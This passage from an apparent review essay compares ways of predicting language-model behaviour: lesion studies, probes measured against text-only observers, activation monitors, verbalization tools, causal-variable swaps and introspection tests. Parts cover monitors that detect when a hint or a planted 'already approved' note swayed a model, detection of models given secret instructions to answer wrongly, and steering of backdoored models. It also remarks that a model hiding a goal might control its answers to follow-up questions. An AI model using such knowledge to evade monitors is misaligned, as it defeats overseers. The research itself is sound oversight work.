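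The three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A researcher can find a lesion that makes one of a model's answers sound like a patient's, even if damage to models rarely produces a patient's combination of symptoms. Roll and colleagues provide better evidence about how models are organised, because they chose which parts to damage without regard to the symptoms and then counted the symptoms that appeared.

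### Searching until the deficit appears

The October researchers' method shows how much a striking lesion can depend on persistent searching. They silenced each head alone and ranked the heads by how far the answer moved towards the target. They then silenced heads together, adding one at a time in that order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored any heads that the result did not need, which could involve generating some 15,000 more answers. The models had between 128 and 1,600 heads, so there were a huge number of combinations to search. The researchers also used the same answer to find the lesion and to judge whether it had worked.

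Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers from lesioned models, so the search did more than find answers the classifier mislabelled. Still, one of the answers that counted as Broca's aphasia was "You have to ask for it!", which is a complete, grammatical sentence.

A second task provides a fairer test, because the search never used it. In four models, the researchers compared nine pairs of lesions. The lesions in each pair had the same target, but one was found on the Cinderella task and the other on the sandwich task. Only one of these 18 lesions produced its target on both tasks, and the count was also one among all 54 successful lesions. The classifier does not explain this result, because it could detect both types of aphasia in answers to new prompts. When the researchers steered intact models of the same kinds towards Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, it detected the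 intended type in 67 of 153 such answers, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions.

The lesions did cause harm on new prompts, but the harm was general. The damaged models got a median of 4 out of 15 simple comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. They also became less likely to give the correct answers to factual questions, including ones about history. These results don't show a dissociation, because that would require some ability to be spared, as comprehension is in Broca's patients.

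Broca and Wernicke lesions in the same model also shared many heads. A typical pair shared 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, and the 13 pairs together shared 517, about three times as many as expected by chance. Part of this overlap arises because the search breaks ties between equally ranked heads by taking those in earlier layers first, but the overlap stays well above chance without the tied heads. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too. One would expect this if most of the heads mattered to language in general and small differences decided whether a particular answer became Broca-like or Wernicke-like.

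### When other parts make up for the loss

Lesions can exaggerate how specialised a part is, but they can also hide what it does, because undamaged parts may compensate for its loss. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the score of the right word, which needs a lead of 2 points to be chosen. Silencing either head alone doesn't change the chosen word, but silencing both makes the model choose the wrong one. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

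A brain can reorganise over months after a lesion, but a model with fixed weights cannot relearn anything, so any compensation has to happen within a single run. Another part of the model may already be doing the same job, as in the example. Later layers may also respond differently because the lesion has changed their input, which can reduce the harm or add to it.

In the October study, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads in Llama-2-13B-chat could be silenced individually without changing a word of the Cinderella story. Roll and colleagues saw no symptoms after damaging single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. When they damaged several layers at once, removing a quarter of the weights in one feed-forward matrix caused repetition loops in 41% of outputs, while the same damage to one attention matrix left the rate at 2%. These results don't show whether a part does nothing or has a good substitute.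 To find out, researchers have to silence parts together as well as separately, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

In the October study, researchers restored the lesioned heads' normal outputs while the model processed the prompt, but left the heads lesioned while it generated its answers. This removed the aphasia-like pattern for 53 of the 54 lesions and raised the median score on the comprehension and repetition questions from 4 to 8, close to normal. Most of the damage therefore arose while the model was processing the prompt, which nobody could have learned from its garbled answers.

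An experiment that reverses a lesion needs a random control, just as one that creates a lesion does. When the researchers removed the direction linked to a lesion's type of aphasia from the model's activations, the aphasia-like pattern disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, but it also disappeared in 50 or 51 when they removed random directions. Losing the pattern also didn't mean that the model had recovered, since 52 of the 53 answers without it were gibberish.

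### From the damaged model to the intact one

Lesion profiles help predict what further damage will do, which is useful, for example, when shrinking a model by removing parts. A profile would add to behavioural tests only if it predicted the intact model's behaviour on new inputs better than the model's ordinary test scores do. None of these studies was designed to test that.

Some of Hanna and colleagues' results suggest predictions. If formal tasks rely on similar circuits, further training that changes one formal skill should affect other formal skills more than functional ones. A researcher could check this by training a model on verb agreement and retesting it on all the formal and functional tasks. The prediction would have to be more accurate than an easier behavioural one, based on how closely scores on two tasks rise and fall together across many models. Hanna and colleagues did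 not make that comparison.

Li and colleagues' experiment on bracket networks comes closest to a success, because the lesion had effects that did not show up in accuracy on ordinary strings. But the researchers needed the unusual strings to see those effects, and they based their forecast on the attention pattern rather than the lesion.

A direct test would take many models with the same ordinary scores, lesion them all in the same way, and check whether their symptom profiles help predict which ones fail on new kinds of input. Roll and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt that they would. Their three model families had almost the same mix of symptoms, with an average similarity of about 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models before and after instruction tuning, which behave quite differently in ordinary use, had profiles that correlated at 0.86. A profile that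 hardly varies between models can't help much in predicting how they will differ. The total number of symptoms varied far more, falling by 81% with instruction tuning, so how easily lesions disrupt a model may predict its failures better than the mix of symptoms they produce.

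## Probes compared with observers who see only the text

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether probes improve on a behavioural forecast, a comparison the lesion studies did not make. They gave another predictor the same training labels as the probe and the same or nearly the same text, but not the activations that produced the behaviour. The probes have usually predicted only slightly better than the other predictor, or no better.

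### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether a model will answer trivia questions correctly. The researcher puts thousands of questions to the model, saves its activation at the last word of each question, and marks the answers right or wrong. A common kind of probe, logistic regression, then turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number times its weight. Training adjusts w and the constant b until p is high for questions the model got right and low for the others. The researcher then scores the probe on questions left out of training.

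A probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, for example, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a second probe of the same design to predict those labels. The labels follow no rule, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it scores nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about how the model represents grammar. Researchers also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, or replace the trained weights with random ones of the same overall size.

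A probe can pass all these checks and still add nothing to what the text shows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They then trained new probes on the model's activations for a list of only the names and nouns in each question. The new probes kept about three-quarters of the original probes' advantage over guessing on two of three sets of factual questions, and just over half on the third. This may be because some topics are more obscure than others, which anyone can see by reading the question.

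### One model's activations against another's

Ashuach and colleagues treat an activation as holding two kinds of information. Public information is about the question, such as its subject, and any model that reads the question can pick it up. Private information is about the model itself, such as whether it has retrieved the fact it needs. Private information is the privileged information defined earlier, limited here to what helps predict whether the model will answer correctly.

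To look for it, they trained a self-probe on the target model's activations and outside probes on the activations of other models reading the same questions. Each probe predicted whether the target would answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B each served as the target in turn, and a fourth model, which turns text into numbers but does not write answers, served only as an observer. Outside probes are a strong comparison because they use the same questions and labels, and the activations of a model that reads equally well. They lack only the information that depends on the target's weights.

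On the full test sets, the outside probes generally did about as well as the self-probes. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were usually the best for predicting the other models' answers too, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models' private information about their own correctness was hidden by agreement between the models, rather than absent. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If an outside probe detects that its own model knows an answer, it will therefore usually be right about the target model too.

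In an invented example of the effect, two models are either both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions. The table gives the number of questions on which each probe correctly predicts whether the target succeeds.

| Probe | 800 agreed | 200 disputed | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-probe | 600 (75%) | 110 (55%) | 710 (71%) |
| Outside probe | 600 (75%) | 90 (45%) | 690 (69%) |
| Outside probe, better judge of difficulty | 620 (77.5%) | 90 (45%) | 710 (71%) |

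The self-probe scores ten percentage points higher than the observer on the disputed questions but only two points higher overall. If the observer is slightly better at recognising hard questions, the overall lead disappears, even though the observer still has no information about the target's memory.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored their existing probes on the disputed questions alone. The self-probe now beat every outside probe on factual questions, in all nine combinations of target and question set, but had no advantage on maths.

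The advantage on factual questions is about 5%, but this is not five points of AUC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

(self-probe's AUC − best outside probe's AUC) / (1 − best outside probe's AUC)

The researchers also added a larger observer, Qwen-3-32B. On factual questions, the self-probes of the three original models led by 0.015 to 0.034 AUC averaged over layers, and by 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. For Gemma on one set of trivia questions, the average lead was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. This implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Even the self-probe therefore did hardly better than guessing on these disputed questions.

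Some of this lead may come from the outside probe doing unusually badly. On a disputed question, the observer succeeds where the target fails, or the reverse, so any private information about the observer's success that the outside probe has learned to use will make its predictions worse. That is why the outside probes in the invented example score below 50% on these questions. The lead would still be evidence that at least one of the models has private information, but it would overstate how much the target's activations add for an observer who has only the question.

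The tie on the full test sets does not rule out added value either. Measuring it as Hewitt and colleagues did in *Conditional probing* would require training a probe on both models' activations and testing how much better it performs than the outside probe.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that private information helps with facts but not with maths because models differ in which facts they have memorised, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any capable reader can see. The results by layer fit this account. On factual questions, the self-probe had no lead in the early layers, gained one at about the tenth to fifteenth layer, and then extended it, as it would if the model retrieves facts partway through its computation. This evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to alter the activations linked to a successful retrieval and check whether the answers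 change.

### The same words in a different run

An activation depends on the input and the weights. Ashuach's group kept the input the same and changed the weights by switching to another model. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed the input.

Their models read posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, followed by a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". Each model answered A or B without writing any reasoning. The researchers also ran each post without the hint, so they knew when the hint had changed the answer. They trained a monitor to detect those cases. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the model had answered, and it could use the stored activations for the whole conversation.

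They first checked that a monitor of this kind could detect something invisible in the text. They added a random direction to the activations in some conversations and subtracted it in others, and the monitor learned to distinguish the two cases.

For the main experiment they trained separate monitors on four versions of each conversation:

- the original
- a paraphrase of the post
- the original words packed into a single message, with tags to mark who had written what
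- an exact replay, preceded by a system prompt explaining that it was a replay.

Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROCs, along with those of two simpler methods.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model, with no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer confidence | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
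| Monitor, paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The monitor trained on the original computation performed best for every model, but it beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the lead was about 0.004, and its confidence interval included zero. Paraphrasing lowered performance by 0.07 to 0.10, so the exact wording of the post matters much more than the layout of the conversation.

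This shows that an evaluator who has the transcript and the weights can later recover most of what the monitor needs. Oldfield and colleagues relied on this for their "original" condition, in which they fed the recorded words back through the model. Monitors trained on the resulting activations did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live activations. The altered conversations still went through the target model's own weights, so their results do not show that a reader of the text alone could have done as well.

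The answer-confidence method needs no monitor at all. It scores each case by

ln(probability of the other answer) − ln(probability of the hinted answer)

The score is −0.2 if the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 55%, and −4.6 if it gave 99%. A narrow preference for the hinted answer suggests that the hint decided the answer. These probabilities are part of the model's output, and many companies that sell access to closed models report them, so an evaluator can often use this method without seeing any activations.

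However, it fails in some cases. In a second task, a model reviewed proposed code changes. Its input contained a planted note claiming that a human had already approved the change, and the monitor had to detect when the note had altered the model's verdict. For Qwen3-14B, answer confidence scored 0.56 and the monitor 0.94. For Gemma-4-12B, confidence scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance.

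Answer confidence also did badly on posts where a paraphrase changed the outcome. In 13% to 17% of the test posts, depending on the model, rewording the post changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and so changed whether the hint had made a difference. Every method did worse on these posts than on the rest, with answer confidence scoring up to 0.275 lower. The monitor trained on the original computation had the highest average score on these posts for all four models, often by a wider margin than on the full set. Like the disputed trivia questions, these posts are cases where a small difference in the text or the model leads to a different answer. Access to the original activations seems to help most in such cases, although they are a minority and hard for every method.

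### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe measures only what it was built to measure. Several newer tools instead use a second language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences, or to answer any question about it. This makes them more flexible but adds a new source of error, because the second model may draw on information from its own training instead of what the activation contains.

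Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two of these tools, LIT and Patchscopes. Earlier papers had tested both on questions such as which currency a country uses, giving the tool the target model's activations for a text that mentioned the country. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave the text itself to an ordinary copy of the target model and asked it the same questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the copy scored 0.64 on average, LIT also scored 0.64, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the copy scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

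They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction matched LIT's on most tasks. A tool could therefore pass the old tests by reconstructing the text and answering from general knowledge.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the tools' own, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. Both tools scored zero on all six kinds of question about these people, although the target had learned the answers. The tools began to succeed after the researchers trained the describing model on facts from the same invented world.

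The most revealing test reversed this arrangement, so that the describing model had information about the invented people and the target did not. A faithful tool should have found none of this information in the target. Instead, Patchscopes gave the "right" favourite game 50% of the time, and LIT gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Lucky guesses somewhat inflated the Patchscopes figure, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any of many outputs, and each kind of question had at most ten possible answers. Guessed or not, these descriptions are not evidence about the target, because it never had the information.

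### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Even an imperfect description might help someone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted, most of it in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. The original parameter names had misled it: when the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

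An automated system found thousands of such oddities and tested edits to the prompts. The researchers chose some edits that had changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and others that had changed it by at most 15. For each edit, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a description of the edit, and asked how likely the edit was to make a large difference. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The first answered questions about the activations, the second (a natural language autoencoder) described them in sentences, and the third listed the active features.

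None of the tools improved the predictions. Across a range of settings for Gemma-3-27B, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the target and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. They also used another model to try to improve the instructions for each tool overnight, but this did not help.

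The tools' outputs changed Opus's predictions, but made them worse about as often as better. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. The autoencoder's sentences included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked.

Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations. They ruled out steering and similar methods because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. They therefore did not test whether interventions help. Their finding also concerns behaviour caused by something in the prompt, which Opus could read. The same kinds of tool have done better at exposing planted behaviours, where the activations may contain a concept that is not in the prompt.

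Karvonen and colleagues also looked for private information, using a design much like Ashuach's. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had been trained on. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

These tools may be more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. For example, Lapuschkin's group found the source tag on the horse pictures by tracing a classifier's decisions. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the autoencoder had pointed to the cause of some behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models trained before those cases were published, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among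 a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But four cases are few, and someone told only that a classifier was good at recognising horses would be unlikely to guess the source tag.

### Asking the model more questions

Opus had to work from a single transcript, but an evaluator who can still talk to the model can collect more behaviour. This may be a stronger alternative to a probe than any clever reading of the text. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let a model answer a question and then asked it roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it could explain its answer. They recorded the probability of "yes" for each and added a few measures of the model's confidence. They then used a simple linear predictor to predict from these numbers whether the first answer was correct.

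In tests on versions of Llama 3 with 3 to 70 billion parameters, this method often did better than a linear probe on the model's activations. One reason may be that a few dozen numbers are easier to learn from than several thousand activations. A better probe, or more training data, might change the result. But the method also works on closed models, where an outsider cannot train a probe. Sam and colleagues used it to distinguish ordinary copies of GPT-4o-mini from copies with secret instructions to answer wrongly. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 57% for asking the model how confident it was.

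The model's responses seem to be useful, whether or not they are true, mainly because they depend on its weights, much as a bracket network's answer to `)(` does. Unrelated pieces of text, which did not ask the model anything, sometimes worked better than the questions. This is evidence against the explanation that the method works because models know when they are wrong and admit it under questioning. A model that hides a goal might still learn to control its responses. The method also requires many extra queries and, Sam and colleagues note, fails if a model responds to the follow-up questions in the same way every time.

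### Correct answers and answers the model believes

Follow-up questions and probes may do equally well because they measure much the same thing. A model usually accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones when someone asks it to check them. A probe trained to detect correct answers might therefore be detecting answers that the model believes. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by sorting answers into four groups:

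| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Most answers fall into group A or D, where both explanations make the same prediction. The predictions differ for groups B and C, where a probe for correctness should give higher scores to B and a probe for the model's own judgement should give higher scores to C.

The problem shows up in the arithmetic. If each letter stands for the average activation of its group, then

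A − D = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] + ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The first bracket compares accepted answers with rejected ones, and the second compares correct answers with wrong ones. A probe that contrasts A with D adds the two comparisons together, so high accuracy on ordinary cases cannot show which one produces that accuracy.

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it. Lu built simple probes from the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers in one subject, then tried them on answers that the model had misjudged in the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the wrong answers that the model accepted above the correct ones that it rejected. They ranked a random pair this way 57% to 87% of the time, depending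 on the test.

Lu then separated the model's own judgement from correctness. The direction for the model's own judgement carried over from one subject to the other in every test, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The direction for correctness scored between 0.17 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Shuffled labels and random directions did not reproduce this contrast, and it remained after Lu controlled for answer length and the probability the model assigned to each answer.

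Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. If the model's judgement is usually right, a probe that detects it will still predict correct answers well. But an evaluator could get the same judgement by asking the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" A probe that only predicts the model's reply adds little, unless the evaluator has reason to think that the model will not answer honestly.

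### Working back from behaviour to activations

If behaviour can so often replace a probe, it might also reveal what the activations look like. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models and 5,000 common nouns. They measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of words, then tried to recover those similarities from two word-association tasks. In both tasks, the model was shown a word. In the first, it chose the two most closely related words from a list of 16, and in the second, it named any five words it associated with the one shown. Words that drew similar responses counted as similar.

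The similarities from the forced choices had an average correlation of 0.43 with those in the activations, compared with 0.18 for free association. A forced choice makes the model compare words it would never have mentioned unprompted, whereas free associations for different words rarely overlap enough to compare. Forced choices also revealed D.B.'s blindsight.

The activations of the other seven models were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.74. Most of what a model's activations contain about the similarity of common nouns is therefore public in Ashuach's sense, and someone could learn it from a different model.

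Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour revealed anything specific to that model by predicting its internal similarities between words left out of the training. Other models' activations and two older language tools explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding the target model's own behaviour, measured in more than two million trials per model, raised this to only 58.7%. The gain was sometimes much larger. For example, Gemma-2-9B's behaviour explained another 16% of the variation when the researchers averaged each word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences.

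## Information that is present but not used

A probe can read a property off a network's activations even if the network's answer does not depend on it. Suppose a network computes two numbers, a and b, and answers "yes" whenever a is above zero. The number b is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, but no later layer uses it. A probe on b will identify medical questions perfectly, yet changing b will not change any answer. The probe would be just as accurate if later layers did use b, so researchers have to change b and check the answers to tell the two cases apart. They faced the same problem with rabbit neurons whose activity tracks a blink they do not control.

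A positive result from such a test is easier to interpret than a negative one. If changing b makes no difference, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, just as other attention heads can compensate when one is disabled. A network may also use some information for one task but not another.

### Questions without an answer

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, seems not to use some of the information available to it. The SelfAware question set contains 2,338 questions with known answers and 1,031 without, such as questions about the future or matters of opinion. By the fifteenth layer, a probe could tell the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%. The model declined to answer only about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

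The table shows where the questions fell along an "answerability" direction, which runs from the average activation for unanswerable questions to the average for answerable ones.

| Question | What the model did | Number | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
| Answerable | Declined | 641 | +1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Declined | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

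The model declined 27% of the answerable questions and 24% of the unanswerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether an answer existed. The unanswerable questions that it answered lay furthest towards the negative end of the answerability signal. If the signal caused the refusals, the declined questions should have lain further in that direction than the answered ones. One possible explanation is that the most clearly unanswerable questions are also the silliest and lead the model to respond playfully.

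This is good evidence of a gap between what a probe can read and what the model does, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the signal. Proving that would require an intervention, such as steering along the answerability direction and counting refusals, which the experiment did not include. A small language model decided which responses counted as refusals, and only 15 of its decisions were checked by hand. The answerable questions came from existing quiz collections, so someone reading only the text might have told them apart from the unanswerable ones nearly as well as the probe did.

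Even so, the result helps a developer decide how to fix the model. If the activations already differ between the two kinds of question, the developer should work on getting the model to act on that difference. That may be hard. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu et al., 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model of similar size, could not reliably use its internal information to correct its outputs.

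### Grammar, meaning and hidden triggers

The same gap appears in tests of basic language skills. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of measuring these skills using minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect. "The keys are here" and "the keys is here" differ in form, while "a robin can fly" and "a robin can knit" differ in whether they make sense. The usual test checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. He and colleagues also trained probes on each layer's activations to tell the two sentences apart.

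Both the probes and the behavioural tests showed that the models handled form better than meaning. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the models' performance on the tests but hardly changed what the probes could detect. The tuning may have taught the models to use information they already had.

He and colleagues call what the probes read "competence", a linguist's term for the knowledge behind a person's speech. Probe results don't justify that term, because people draw on their competence in English when they speak, whereas a probe may pick up a by-product that doesn't affect the model's choice of words.

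Harabor, Ye and colleagues (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026) tried to use a probe's direction to change the behaviour of 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They built the direction from six questions that Anthropic had published for making a probe that detects such models. Steering along this direction to switch the backdoors off worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

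A direction that fails in this way can still be useful for detection. It may track an effect of the backdoor, and changing that effect would leave the backdoor in place.

### Finding a variable by swapping activations

To find information that a model does use, researchers can copy part of an activation from one input into another and check whether the answer changes as expected. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to locate the steps in a model's computation, and then uses them to predict the model's mistakes.

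In one of their tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether a price lay within a range. A simple account of the task has two intermediate variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is "yes" only if both are true. Finding the upper-limit variable takes a few steps:

1. Run the model on a base input, such as "between $5 and $10" with a price of $12. The price fails only the upper-limit check, so the answer is "no".
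2. Run it on a source input, such as "between $2 and $9" with a price of $4, which passes both checks.
3. Run the base input again, but replace part of its activation with the same part from the source input.
4. Check the answer. If the copied part carries the result of the upper-limit check, the model should now say "yes", even though $12 is outside the range.

The variable may be spread over many of the activation's 4,096 numbers, each of which also carries other information. Huang and colleagues therefore let an algorithm learn which combination of numbers to copy. The new activation is

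r_new = (I − P) r_base + P r_source

where P extracts the learned combination and I − P leaves everything else. The algorithm adjusts P until the answers after swapping match the ones the simple account predicts. The researchers trained it on 10,000 pairs of inputs that the model had answered correctly. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer measures how well the search has worked.

### From the variable to a forecast

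After locating a variable, Huang and colleagues used it to judge answers to new inputs. They called their best method counterfactual simulation. In another of their tasks, the model must complete a text like "Carol and Dan were working at the school. Dan decided to give a book to" with the name that appears only once. The internal variable is whether that name comes first or second.

Suppose that the model says "Carol", the first name. The researchers copy its position variable into an example that it has already solved, such as one where Alice and Bob are working and Alice gives something away. The correct answer there is "Bob", but with "first" copied in, the model should say "Alice". They repeat this with k solved examples and calculate

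score = (number of swaps that give the predicted answer) / k

A low score suggests that "Carol" did not come from the mechanism behind the model's correct answers, and so is more likely to be wrong. The method needs no examples of failure, which helps when failures are rare. But it has to run the model k times for every answer it checks.

If the researchers take the expected position from the model's own answer, a model that consistently computes the wrong position will pass. If they take it from the question, they already know the right answer and don't need a forecast. The names and prices tasks are therefore useful for testing the method, but a short program could mark the answers. The method would be more valuable for questions of fact, where nobody has worked out the answer in advance.

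### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues used five tasks. Besides prices and names, the model had to give the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and pretend, as instructed, to know nothing about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage came from. Half of the answers in each test set were right and half wrong, and every method had to rank them.

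Counterfactual simulation was compared with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its own words, and with an ordinary probe on the last word of the prompt. On inputs like those used for training, the average AUROC over the five tasks was about 0.90 for simulation, 0.88 for the probe and 0.81 for confidence. For MMLU alone, confidence did slightly better than simulation, at 0.81 compared with 0.79.

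The researchers then changed the inputs in ten ways that left the task the same. The table gives results for seven of them. For confidence, each row gives the best result from four versions, which favours confidence a little.

| Task and change | Confidence | Last-word probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
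| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Cities: misleading examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: extra, distracting option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, though some of its leads were small. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. On the longer passages, confidence did best by a clear margin once the researchers measured it on the words that contained the answer. The choice of words also mattered for their own method, which scored only 0.62 on the currency change when they compared the model's opening words instead of its final yes or no.

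In the cities task, confidence scored lower when the inputs were stranger, but simulation did not. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city in a different country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74 at best, while simulation still scored 0.93.

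These comparisons do not separate the effect of method from the effect of location, because simulation uses a different method and is applied to a different part of the network. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels, at the location of the causal variable. On familiar inputs for prices and cities, it scored exactly the same as the last-word probe (0.955 and 0.895), so an evaluator could not have used those scores to decide which probe to trust. On the unfamiliar inputs, the probe at the causal location did better in all four cases, by 0.02 to 0.10.

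Confidence is a fairly weak behavioural baseline. Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with follow-up questions like those used by Sam and colleagues, or with asking the same question in several ways. Their results show that causal information can predict mistakes that confidence misses, but not how much this information adds to the best behavioural test.

### Why causes should outlast correlations

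Suppose a model gets 90% of short questions right and 50% of long ones. A probe that detects only length will predict correct answers reasonably well on a mix of the two. If every new question is long, the probe gives them all the same score and its AUROC drops to 0.5. A probe that detects whether the model retrieved the right country can still predict correct answers, because the model uses the country to compute its answer. As long as the model still works that way, a failed retrieval will lead to a wrong answer whether the question is short or long.

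A correlation can even reverse. When Huang and colleagues reworded the names task as a story followed by a question, the last-word probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing.

A variable can strongly affect a model's answer and still be a poor predictor of the model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues found this with some early-layer variables, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not it went on to make a mistake. To predict mistakes, an evaluator needs to measure a step that sometimes fails and whose failure makes the answer wrong.

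The other condition is that the model keeps working the same way. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that a causal account can pass every test on one set of inputs and still mispredict the next input. For example, doubling and squaring give the same results for 0 and 2. Someone who tested a squaring network only on those numbers could conclude that it doubles its input, and would then expect it to turn 3 into 6 instead of 9. Swapping activations between the tested inputs would not reveal the mistake. A reply to the puzzle correctly points out that causal models always assume some range of inputs, but this means the evidence is weakest for the unfamiliar inputs that matter most in safety testing.

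Prediction doesn't always require an intervention, either. Observing attention patterns was enough for the bracket networks, as *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann et al., 2024) also found. An evaluator who only wants to make predictions can use any signal that stays reliable on new inputs, but showing what the model is using requires an intervention.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

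Interventions can also test what a model says about itself. Models learn from human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can describe an inner state fluently whether or not they are in it. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that researchers cannot distinguish real introspection from invention through conversation alone, because nobody knows what the correct report would be.

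Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this problem in 2025 by planting the state himself. He added a pattern of activation that represents a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The prompt contained no hint of bread, so a reader could not have guessed the answer from the text. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to targeted neurosurgery.

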